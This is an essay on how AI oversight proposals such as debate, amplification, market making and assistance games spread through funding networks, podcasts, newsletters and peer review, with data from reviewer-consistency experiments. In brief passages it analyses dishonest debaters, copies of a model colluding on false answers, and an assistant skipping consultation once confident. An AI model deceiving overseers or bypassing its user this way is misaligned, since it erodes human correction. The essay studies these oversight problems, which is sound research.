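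If one foundation supplies much of the money, its staff's opinions can affect what the whole field works on. Many funders of AI safety have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Transformer describes researchers and grantmakers who work in the same few buildings, share friends and sometimes date each other. For example, METR has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving. The worry is that a group this close may mistake its shared opinions for facts and put too much money into a few favourite ideas.

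The article's most pointed accusation, however, concerns interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the enthusiasm for one branch of it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, grantmakers can influence what the field works on, but in this case they led it towards an alternative to oversight.

One defence of the personal ties between funders and researchers is that researchers had hardly anyone else to ask for money. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, and the people who cared about the problem worked on it almost alone for nearly a decade. A researcher who refused money from friends of friends might have had none. The shortage of funders explains why the ties exist, but it also makes them matter more, because anyone the main funder turned down had few others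 to apply to.

Another reply is that Open Philanthropy also backed rival approaches, often with larger sums. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a $5.16 million grant to Hendrycks's organisation in the same month that the Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million. The 2023 review lists Open Philanthropy as the main funder of reward-learning research by groups like Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received about $12.2 million in 2021. In 2024 a joint programme with the US National Science Foundation granted $18 million, mostly to academics applying ordinary safety engineering to AI. More recently, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended over $70 million for Redwood, best known for its work on AI control.

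This is good evidence that the foundation didn't fund only Christiano's and Irving's ideas. It is weaker evidence against favouritism, since people with different ideas can belong to the same circle. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, for example, co-wrote the 2018 amplification preprint. The sums are also hard to compare, because some of these organisations do much more than research, and an organisation may not ask for more money than it can use.

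To test for favouritism, we would need to see the proposals that funders rejected. The Alignment Project alone turned down more than 700, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many, "even good ones". If unconnected researchers proposed oversight research as good as the funded work, the ties probably did the field some harm. Funders seldom publish what they reject, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

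## Podcasts, newsletters, courses and researchers' own accounts

People outside the circle of researchers whom funders trusted could learn about amplification and debate by hearing the inventors explain their ideas on podcasts, reading summaries in a weekly newsletter, or taking a course. These sources often conveyed researchers' doubts more frankly than the papers did, and they influenced which proposals newcomers heard about first.

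### Christiano's doubts in 2018

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers that could do a lot of good. Its podcast host, Robert Wiblin, interviewed Christiano in 2018, and the transcript is in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. The producer called the first session his favourite episode so far, and they later recorded another 90 minutes. In the show notes, Wiblin called the episode the top resource he would now recommend to people who wanted to influence how AI develops. The notes use debate to draw readers in, with the question of whether a non-expert could work out which of two disagreeing experts is right.

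Christiano was less confident than the episode's title suggested. His main worry about debate was that it might not favour the truth at all when the subject is far beyond the judge, rather than that judges are biased. He imagined a clever, well-trained judge who knows no calculus, can't learn the physics during the debate, and has to decide between two quantum physicists arguing about a particle accelerator. He could imagine this working, but found it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". He expected honesty to have no advantage with weak enough judges. For debate to work, there must therefore be a level of judging ability above which longer debates lead to more accurate answers, and humans must be above it. He didn't know whether either condition held.

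Random mistakes worried him much less. He told Wiblin that a judge who was wrong 40% of the time would be fine if the errors were random, because they would average out. If 101 such judges voted independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if all the judges fall for the same slick argument, adding more of them doesn't help. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if an experiment reports only average accuracy.

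Christiano thought that amplification and debate would very likely succeed or fail together, because they depend on the same facts. If so, counting them as two separate chances of success would be too optimistic.

Wiblin read out an email that called amplification the most promising approach, "largely because it's the only real, actual proposal that anyone has made". Christiano agreed that very few people were trying to write down a complete scheme. He said that MIRI cared about the question but thought a direct attempt was doomed, and that most machine-learning researchers saw little value in planning so far ahead. According to him, these researchers found debate interesting but were waiting to see whether anyone could build a system that used it to do something new.

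This is one participant's impression, but it suggests that amplification and debate stood out in 2018 because they had few competitors. It also suggests another reason the conferences took an interest in oversight so late. The researchers who submit and review papers may have wanted working systems first, so a better-written proposal might not have persuaded them.

Christiano also said in the interview that listeners who wanted to see a system do something interesting with debate should perhaps come back in six months. By the second half of 2019, his team was working with human debaters instead.

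### Barnes on debate after she had left it

In 2021, Beth Barnes discussed her OpenAI debate project on AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in which Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their technical work. She said "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the project. She had been "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be AI models, looking for dishonest ways to win debates and then changing the rules. Someone who knew the work only from citations in later theory papers might imagine a more formal study.

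Barnes also gave a practical reason to study debate rather than amplification. Testing an amplification tree with 30 questions takes about 30 people, because nobody answering one question should know the whole context. A debate follows a single path through the tree, so it needs only two debaters and a judge. Researchers may therefore have favored debate partly because its experiments need fewer people, which has nothing to do with whether it is the better way to supervise AI.

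When Barnes first heard of debate, she thought it looked unpromising "given how dismal political debate is". She came to think that people had never tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth, and that AI debates can use rules that human debates can't, such as letting someone question an earlier copy of a debater. Debate also appealed to her as a reasonable version of the best anyone could hope for. She thought that if humans can't favour the truth even slightly when two debaters are evenly matched, the prospects for oversight are bad in general. That argument is a much weaker recommendation than the 2018 preprint's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

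She warned that debate is poor at extracting knowledge a model has learned from patterns in a lot of data. A model might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training, and a judge could check the rule only by going through all that data again.

Barnes also told listeners that she no longer worked on debate. When AXRP (2022) interviewed Geoffrey Irving the following year, the episode notes recommended Barnes's interview as a primer. Newcomers who followed that advice learned about debate from a former debate researcher who knew its problems very well.

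### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, sent out the first Alignment Newsletter on 9 April 2018, about a month before the debate preprint. He summarised new papers and forum posts every week, often with his own opinion, and added them all to a searchable spreadsheet. He treated posts and papers alike, which was useful when academic search engines covered posts poorly. One reader said that without the newsletter they wouldn't know how to find all the new work.

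In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah estimated that technical and policy researchers could account for at most 100 to 200 of his 889 subscribers. To find out who the others were, he looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Four belonged to the existential risk community, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, three were students, three were interested in AI and existential risk, and two worked with AI start-ups. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and he couldn't easily identify the other five. The newsletter therefore reached some people outside the existential risk community, though Shah found it very hard to tell why they had subscribed.

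Two years later, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* gave new figures. The last row of the table is the click rate multiplied by the number of subscribers.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Opened a typical issue | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Clicked a link | 10–15% | About 4% |
| People clicking a link | About 90–130 | About 100 |

Subscribers nearly tripled, and the number of readers opening a typical issue roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950, but only about as many as before clicked through to the originals. By 2021 Shah was summarising fewer items and explaining them more fully, so readers had less need to click. Some may have found the papers elsewhere, but many probably knew a lot of the work only through his account. By May 2022 the newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*.

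Shah worried that this could cause an information cascade, in which people become too confident in a belief because everyone around them holds it, even though they all got it from the same source. He thought the risk was small. The newsletter had often repeated his disagreement with the older picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, yet that picture was still common among researchers. This is some reassurance, but dislodging an established view is harder than spreading a new one that nobody has strong opinions about.

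Shah's policy on criticism may have mattered more. He kept strong critiques out of the public newsletter and shared them in a private version with colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He reasoned that about nine times in ten, talking to the researchers behind a paper would improve his opinion of it, and he didn't want to spread unfair criticism to most of the field or alienate people. This was considerate and probably often right, but it gave public readers a more favourable picture of the research than his colleagues got, and a newcomer deciding what to work on would have wanted the critiques.

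By 2021 Shah was also choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He announced this and told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. In a draft summary of the post on obfuscated arguments, he wrote that he wasn't sure whether the problem would matter in practice and wanted to see more work on it.

### Eleven proposals and a course

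Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* gave newcomers something like a menu. It began as an Alignment Forum post in May 2020. Claire Wang and Rob Bensinger helped Hubinger turn it into a paper, which he posted as a preprint that December. He assessed every proposal in the same four ways:

- **Outer alignment:** would a system that did perfectly on its training objective be doing what people want?
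- **Inner alignment:** would training actually produce a system that pursues that objective, and not something else that merely looked similar during training?
- **Training competitiveness:** could a developer train the system without falling far behind less careful rivals?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the finished system be about as capable as theirs?

Hubinger wrote in the abstract that earlier work had mostly examined one proposal at a time, or had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. Shah was glad the post existed because he knew of no single article that gave a full picture of even one of the proposals. Readers had to piece them together from several blog posts, although the debate and amplification preprints had been out for about two years. A preprint could describe a training method precisely without explaining how it would fit into a complete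 plan for safe AI.

The abstract lists amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling among the "major contenders". They had certainly received more attention than most ideas, but in May 2020 the evidence for them still came from toy experiments and inconclusive trials with people. The eleven proposals were also more alike than a reader might expect. By Shah's count, seven combined one of those three methods with a technique for catching hidden problems. A commenter worried that the field was converging on roughly equivalent approaches, and suspected that most junior researchers had little idea which very different directions might be promising. Hubinger himself thought the community hadn't explored the full range of approaches.

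Other introductions also gave these proposals a prominent place. Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* listed amplification and debate first among agendas for building safe AI, though he never finished the document and now labels it extremely out of date. Hubinger's list also reached listeners through a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*. These sources all drew on the same small community, so a newcomer who met the same few ideas in a forum post, a guide and a podcast might have mistaken them for independent endorsements.

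Courses covered the problems too. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published an audio version of the post in which Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, narrated for its AI Safety Fundamentals course. To its credit, the course gave listeners the most serious known objection to debate, from two people who had worked on it. However, the team admitted in the post's comments that it hadn't tested the finding systematically, and recordings of posts usually leave out the comments.

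### Counting the newcomers

It is much harder to say how many people took up oversight because of this material. Shah's sample describes his subscribers but doesn't show whether any of them changed career. In a comment on his 2019 retrospective, a reader used a survey of effective altruists to estimate that about 1,000 people were considering a career in AI safety, while Shah would have guessed 100 to 200. With estimates this far apart, nobody could work out what share of these people a podcast had recruited. A better survey would cover what first interested oversight researchers and include people who read the same material but chose something else.

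Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. This suggests that far more people wanted to enter the field by 2025, but ChatGPT and the general rise of AI are at least as likely to explain the increase as any podcast or reading list.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues used a different method to study how people enter the field in a 2024 article in *First Monday*. The work came out of collaborations at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

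Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways in which the community sustains itself and spreads its ideas: online community-building (including forums and career advice), AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Oversight fits this description well. 80,000 Hours gave career advice and interviewed Christiano, the forums hosted the arguments, and the ELK contest offered prizes for work on a problem the organisers had defined. Members also bring the community's ideas to the companies, universities and policy organisations they join.

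The article begins with an imagined student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers in their spare time. Ahmed and colleagues believe many real careers resemble this one. But an imagined career can't show how common the route is, or whether the student would have ended up in AI safety anyway.

The study also deliberately omits an in-depth look at neighbouring communities, such as researchers who work on the present-day harms of AI. Other academic fields have their own reading lists, prizes and career advice, so without a comparison it is hard to tell how unusual this community is. The study is most useful as an account of how the community's parts fit together. It doesn't try to measure whether they led people to choose better or worse ideas, or whether oversight would have attracted as much work without them.

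### Researchers' reasons for choosing oversight

Christiano told Wiblin why he studied ways to align AI systems like those that already existed, instead of waiting for a better theory of intelligence. He thought existing methods might go further than people expected, which would leave little time to prepare. Even if future systems also used new techniques, they would probably include the current ones. He also said a concrete picture of what AI might look like made the problem "relatively easy to actually work on".

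He gave a similar defence of amplification in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He expected it to share subproblems with whatever mattered later, even if it turned out not to be the answer. If he was right, the time spent on amplification wasn't wasted when interest moved on. This is a sensible reason to back an uncertain idea, but it is hard to test because almost any project has something in common with its successors.

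Christiano had left OpenAI by early 2021. In *AMA*, a forum question-and-answer session that spring, he said he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work and thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. His account supports the impression that he took his research programme with him when he changed employers.

Topics in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* include how Irving took inspiration from amplification and AlphaGo. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about his research on debate between AI systems, Sam Bowman described his agenda as a fork of older alignment ideas, especially the 2018 debate preprint, along with related work by Irving, Amanda Askell, Barnes and Hubinger. He also credited a colleague at Anthropic with helping to write the agenda up coherently.

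Supporters of debate also tried to attract people from other disciplines. At a 2018 conference for effective altruists in London, Askell explained the method and argued that social scientists could help teach AI systems about human values. Christiano told Wiblin that oversight needed people who could run experiments with humans, as well as philosophers and machine-learning researchers.

Statements like these are good evidence of what people had read or heard and of the reasons they were willing to give. They are most reliable when made soon after the decision, as Christiano's was in 2021. Years later, people tend to simplify the story and credit a single post or conversation. Even an accurate memory doesn't show what would have happened without the post. Bowman's list shows which works he thought deserved credit, but he might have heard of debate from a colleague before he read any of them.

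The people who give interviews are also unrepresentative of those who worked on these proposals. Barnes stopped working on debate, but she was well known enough for a podcast to ask her about it. Somebody who read about amplification in 2018, spent six months on it and then left for an ordinary software job has probably never told an interviewer why. If many of these people gave up because they thought the idea was bad, the available accounts make it look more convincing than it was.

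### Scrutiny, speed and easy problems

Researchers who know these venues well disagree about whether the venues have helped the field. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, thinks the field has lost scrutiny and credibility by avoiding academic venues. The researchers he asked told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to, but these reasons don't show that a forum is better at finding mistakes.

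Krueger made his criticism on LessWrong itself, warning that unsupported claims on the site led some established academics to conclude that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which beginners are most confident. Even good work suffers if the people best able to criticise it don't read it. Transformer also reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Nobody in the article makes the same complaint about oversight, but the problem probably isn't limited to interpretability.

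Defenders of informal publication mostly argue that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write papers. They also have reason to doubt the quality of the reviews they would get, because overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT often enough that ICML has publicly condemned the practice.

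The argument from speed is convincing for tests of a new model, which may be out of date within months, but weaker for the theory of debate. More than four years passed between the post on obfuscated arguments and the protocol meant to deal with them, so a three-month review would have made little difference. Rejection was the greater danger, because a conference that required results might have turned the post away and left outsiders with nothing to read.

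The other defence is that forums offer detailed public comment. Transformer, although critical of the field's insularity, praises LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for quick, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely offer. The record on oversight supports this up to a point. Commenters made Christiano lower his goals for amplification, and they found real limits in prover-estimator debate, but three theorists found the error in that proposal's main theorem. A forum depends on whoever is interested enough to comment, whereas an editor can at least try to find a reviewer who will check the proof.

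John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, complains instead that the field selects for problems that are easy to work on. The interviews lend this some support. Christiano said ease was one of his reasons for studying existing techniques, and Barnes said debate was much simpler than amplification to try out with people. ELK is a more complicated case. The Alignment Research Center deliberately chose the hardest version of the problem, but most researchers who later took up the name studied versions they could test on current models.

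Choosing a manageable problem is reasonable if solving it helps with the harder one, as Christiano hoped would be true of amplification, but it becomes a mistake when people stop checking whether it helps. Publishing more at conferences, as Krueger would like, might not fix this and could make it worse, because conference reviewers generally want results and easy problems are more likely to produce them.

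## Comparisons that test the effect of venue

The cleanest way to measure a venue's effect would be to publish equally good ideas in randomly assigned venues and see which ones people took up. Nobody has done this with oversight proposals, but conference organisers have tested how consistently their reviewers choose papers, and other researchers have tested whether publicity brings citations. Their results give a rough idea of how much of a proposal's success could come from peer review or attention.

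### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the data and looked up what had happened to the papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees.

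| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | Not counted | 118 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The overall disagreement looks smaller because both committees rejected most submissions. In the 2021 figure, the 118 withdrawn papers also count as agreement, although no committee decided on them. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

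Some of these disagreements were mild. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0% if we count the committees as agreeing when the chair in charge of a paper had marked it as one that could go either way. But on 24 papers, the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 for talks or special mention, the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists.

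Cortes and Lawrence explained the disagreement with a simple model of the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer usually is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. After they corrected for generosity, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27). Careless reviewing can't be the whole explanation, since Beygelzimer and colleagues found that even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

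The scores also did little to predict how often other researchers would cite a paper. After seven years, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace. The most cited of these rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

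That conclusion is probably a little too strong. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range tends to shrink a correlation. Citations are also an unreliable measure of quality. But the pattern has lasted. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.15 for accepted papers at ICLR and 0.09 to 0.10 for those at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023.

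ICLR's growth may have made first-round ratings less reliable. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) modelled a conference that accepts papers on those ratings alone. In the model, 56% of the papers accepted in 2023 would have been accepted again by new reviewers, but only 47% in the round for 2027, when ICLR had eight times as many papers to review. The model leaves out the next stage, when reviewers discuss papers and change their scores. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used final scores and found no clear trend between 2017 and 2025. It estimated that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, though its method somewhat underestimated disagreement when checked against the 2021 experiment.

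None of these studies can detect a preference that all the reviewers share. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers agree on, so if every reviewer undervalued proposals without experiments, their method would treat this bias as good judgment. In 2018, Christiano had the impression that most machine-learning researchers saw little value in planning for far more capable AI. If he was right, two committees might both have rejected a paper on amplification.

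Papers on different subjects may also face different standards. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that a paper's topic helped predict the decision even among papers with the same score. But that doesn't show which topics ICLR treated unfairly, if any.

The NeurIPS experiments can't show how acceptance affects an idea's later success, either. The organisers could have tested this by publishing some of the papers that the two committees disagreed on and rejecting others. But they wanted to be fair to the authors, so in 2021 they accepted all but four of the 203 papers in this group. That left almost no rejected papers of similar quality for comparison.

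### Papers shared on Twitter

Most researchers don't read a conference's full list of papers. Many follow people who select new ones, such as AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who each post preprints to a large audience on Twitter (now X). *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 8,000 papers that these two had shared. It matches each one to a paper from the same venue and year with a similar topic, number of authors and author citation records.

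The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The paper's abstract describes the difference as two to three times, which slightly overstates it for AK.

Matching controls only for the features that the researchers matched. AK and Komatsuzaki shared half of the papers within a day of release, so they weren't reacting to citations. But they may be good at spotting papers that people will cite anyway, for example because the result is surprising or comes from a famous laboratory.

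Weissburg and colleagues tried to account for hidden differences in quality by using review scores as a proxy. Shared papers had about the same scores as their matches, and an adjustment based on the scores reduced the estimated effect of sharing but did not eliminate it. However, they had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. Review scores also barely predict citations, so equal scores are weak evidence that two papers were equally likely to be cited.

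Randomised experiments avoid this problem because chance decides which papers get publicity. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven life scientists with large followings tweeted 110 randomly chosen papers and did not tweet 440 others from the same journals and months. On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others. After three years, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one index and 12% more in another, differences small enough to be due to chance. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* found no benefit among 177 articles after two years, and the tweets didn't even increase downloads.

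These trials make the large differences in the matched study look less like an effect of sharing. They don't settle whether sharing has an effect in AI, where researchers depend much more on preprints and on a few very popular accounts. The life scientists had an average of about 15,000 followers each at the start. A forum also offers more than a tweet, because readers can argue with the author for weeks. But the matched study is still a reason for caution about oversight research, where nobody has attempted even that much matching. If a widely discussed post is followed by a lot of related work, the discussion may have caused the work, or people may have discussed the post because they already found the problem interesting.

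### Market making, a forum post with few followers

Market making is a useful comparison with debate because they are so similar. Evan Hubinger presented it as a development of debate in *AI safety via market making* (2020), which he posted on the Alignment Forum after discussing the ideas with Christiano and others. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. Another, the adversary, looks for an argument that will move the person as far as possible from that forecast.

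Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the predictor forecasts that the person will end up 80% confident that it is. The adversary points out a weak joint, and the person's confidence drops to 30%. In training, the predictor learns to forecast 30% straight away. The adversary may then find a test showing that the joint is strong enough, which raises the person's confidence again. This continues until no argument moves the person's confidence away from the forecast. The forecast works like a market price, which people with new information can move until it reflects everything they know.

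As in debate, the answer is only as good as how the person responds to arguments. If a misleading argument about the joint is more convincing than any correction, the forecast will settle on the wrong answer.

In theory, market making is more powerful than debate. With ideal models and a person who can refer to things too large to read in full, it could settle any question that a computer could answer in any finite amount of time. Debate with cross-examination could settle only questions in NEXP, a smaller class. If researchers had chosen between the proposals by their theoretical power, market making should have attracted at least as much work as debate.

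Market making attracted very little attention. In early 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's topic page *Market making (AI safety technique)* listed only three posts, and Hubinger had written or co-written two of them. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues mentioned market making alongside debate as a more sophisticated option that nobody had yet shown to work. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists it among the proposed methods, but the earlier experiments it describes were on debate.

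The first implementation of market making seems to have been a student's course project. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that existing language models could play the two roles, but Holmes didn't implement the training or claim to have tested whether the method worked.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. A language model gave an answer and a probability, and another copy of the same model argued for a change. The first copy then reconsidered up to ten times, stopping early if its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the gain in accuracy from the first answer to the final one, averaged over the models in each family.

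| Questions | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7% | +6.1% | +5.0% |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | +1.2% | +6.1% | +1.1% |
| General knowledge | +1.0% | +6.7% | +0.9% |
| Moral intuitions | +1.8% | +6.1% | +0.7% |
| Fairness | −1.0% | +10.0% | −0.9% |

The averages combine very different results. Two of the five GPT models got worse on four of the five sets, and most of Llama's gain on common misconceptions came from its largest model. Gho and colleagues compared each model's last answer with its first, so some of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning. A fairer comparison would have given the model as many chances to revise its answer without showing it any arguments. The stopping rule was also loose, since probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 count as settled even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

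The test by Gho and colleagues provides little evidence about Hubinger's proposal. He wanted to train a predictor and an adversary on a person's reactions. Gho and colleagues trained no models and used no human participants, and their judge model was exactly as capable as the model making the arguments. They also credited Hubinger's 2020 post to Holmes, so a count of citations by author would give Hubinger one too few.

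Market making shows that a forum post by a well-connected author isn't enough to start a research programme. Hubinger was a prominent writer on the Forum and later led a team at Anthropic. But debate had a two-year head start, a preprint with a theorem and an experiment, and a team at OpenAI assigned to it, while Hubinger turned to other problems. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, but the lack of anyone working on market making full time seems at least as good an explanation as the lack of a formal paper.

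### Assistance games, a conference paper

Assistance games started in a peer-reviewed venue. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all at Berkeley, presented the idea at NeurIPS in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and an AI system get the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the AI has to work it out from what the person does and says.

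This uncertainty can give the AI a reason to accept correction. Say an assistant is thinking of booking a flight, and believes there is a 60% chance that the flight is worth 10 points to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The assistant can book it without asking, do nothing, or propose it to a user who will say no if it is a bad idea:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{book without asking:}\quad & 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2\\
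\text{do nothing:}\quad & 0\\
\text{ask first:}\quad & 0.6 \times 10 = 6
\end{aligned}$$

Asking is best because the user knows something the assistant doesn't, but the advantage disappears if the assistant becomes confident and the user is unreliable. If the assistant is 99% sure that the flight is a good idea, booking without asking is worth 9.8, while asking a user who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time is worth only 9.4.

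Assistance games deal mainly with an AI that doesn't know what people want. They don't replace debate or amplification, which are meant for cases where people often can't tell whether the AI has done well, as in scalable oversight. Because the proposals address different problems, it is hard to draw conclusions about the effect of venue by comparing their uptake.

Assistance games did well in universities, but companies trained their chatbots with RLHF. Russell made assistance games central to his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to the Center far exceeded all the foundation's grants to Ought, though it also paid for other research.

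An influential early paper on RLHF appeared at the same conference as the one on assistance games, a year later, so venue can't explain why companies preferred RLHF. RLHF was easier to use because it needs only people's ratings. In an assistance game, the AI has to consider many things the person might want and how the person would respond to each action, and for years researchers could solve only small examples. In 2025, nearly a decade after the original paper, a Berkeley group that included Russell and Dragan made a big improvement by training an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft.

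Reputation is another confounder. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and he could have attracted students and donors to the idea even if he had published it on a blog. Peer review may have helped other academics take the idea seriously, but Russell was already well known when the conference accepted his work.

### Multi-agent debate, which has no judge

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues published a preprint on a different method also called debate. Several copies of a language model answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. After a few rounds, the user takes the majority answer. The method is meant to make the models more accurate, not to help a less capable person supervise them.

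If three copies work out the price of a shopping basket and get £42, £42 and £36, the third may see from the others' working that it missed an item and change its answer to £42. But if two copies miss the item, they might talk the third out of the correct answer. Nobody has to judge which copy is right, and no copy gains by exposing another's mistake. A majority of dishonest copies could agree on a false answer.

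*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes oversight debate from "round-robin discussion and majority voting". Many other people call both "debate", so a count of papers with that word in the title would overstate the uptake of the 2018 proposal, perhaps by a lot.

Researchers were already building on the preprint of the original multi-agent debate paper before ICML accepted it in 2024, so the acceptance does not explain the early follow-up work. Timing also helped, because by 2023 anyone could pay a small amount to query a powerful language model, run the method on public tests with known answers, and report a score the same week. In 2018, no language model was good enough to take part in Irving and Christiano's version of debate, and a proper test of that version still needs judges who know less than the debaters.

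Market making could also have been tried on existing models in 2023, but a proper test requires training a predictor on people's reactions. Assistance games need new algorithms. In these cases, ease of testing explains more of the uptake than venue does. Three cases are too few to prove this, and they differ in several other ways, but it fits Wentworth's complaint that the field selects for problems that are easy to work on.

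### Adding review to the forums

Forum users have also discussed whether to review each other's work more formally. LessWrong holds an annual review in which users nominate older posts, write about them and vote on them. In one discussion of it, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, was sceptical that reviews would do much for alignment research. He thought many posts were conceptually confused, but that reviewers would have to reason better than the writers to fix this.

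Another user objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from authors, not fewer. Shah agreed that he had overstated his argument, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. He gave his own feedback mostly in private and mostly on papers. Making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to readers with very different backgrounds.

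Participants also noticed that academic reviewers usually concentrate on the details of a paper, while forum commenters more often discuss whether the whole approach is worthwhile. Forum comments can be more useful to someone choosing a research project, but they leave errors in the details uncorrected. One participant argued that researchers naturally ask for too little criticism from people who don't share their assumptions, because it is unpleasant to receive and takes effort to use. He suggested a journal that would pay its reviewers, reject unsuitable papers within a week and finish the first reviews in two more weeks.

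The Alignment Journal, launched in 2026, is the closest anyone has come to testing the effect of venue. It is too new for us to know whether its reviewers find mistakes that forum readers miss. Its editors could find out by sending some papers to two sets of reviewers, as NeurIPS did, or by planting errors in a few papers with the authors' permission.

Moving to academic venues wouldn't automatically expose safety researchers to people who think differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences. About 83% of collaborations were within one of the two fields, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. These figures cover who writes papers together, not who reads or reviews them, but they show that a field can be insular even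 when all its papers have passed peer review.

### What reviewers, readers and later experiments catch

An independent group can also check a study by repeating it or trying to break its results. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research needs this more than most fields, because a method that works 99.9% of the time may still fail disastrously in the remaining cases. In a pilot study, he coded ten alignment papers for five research practices. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim.

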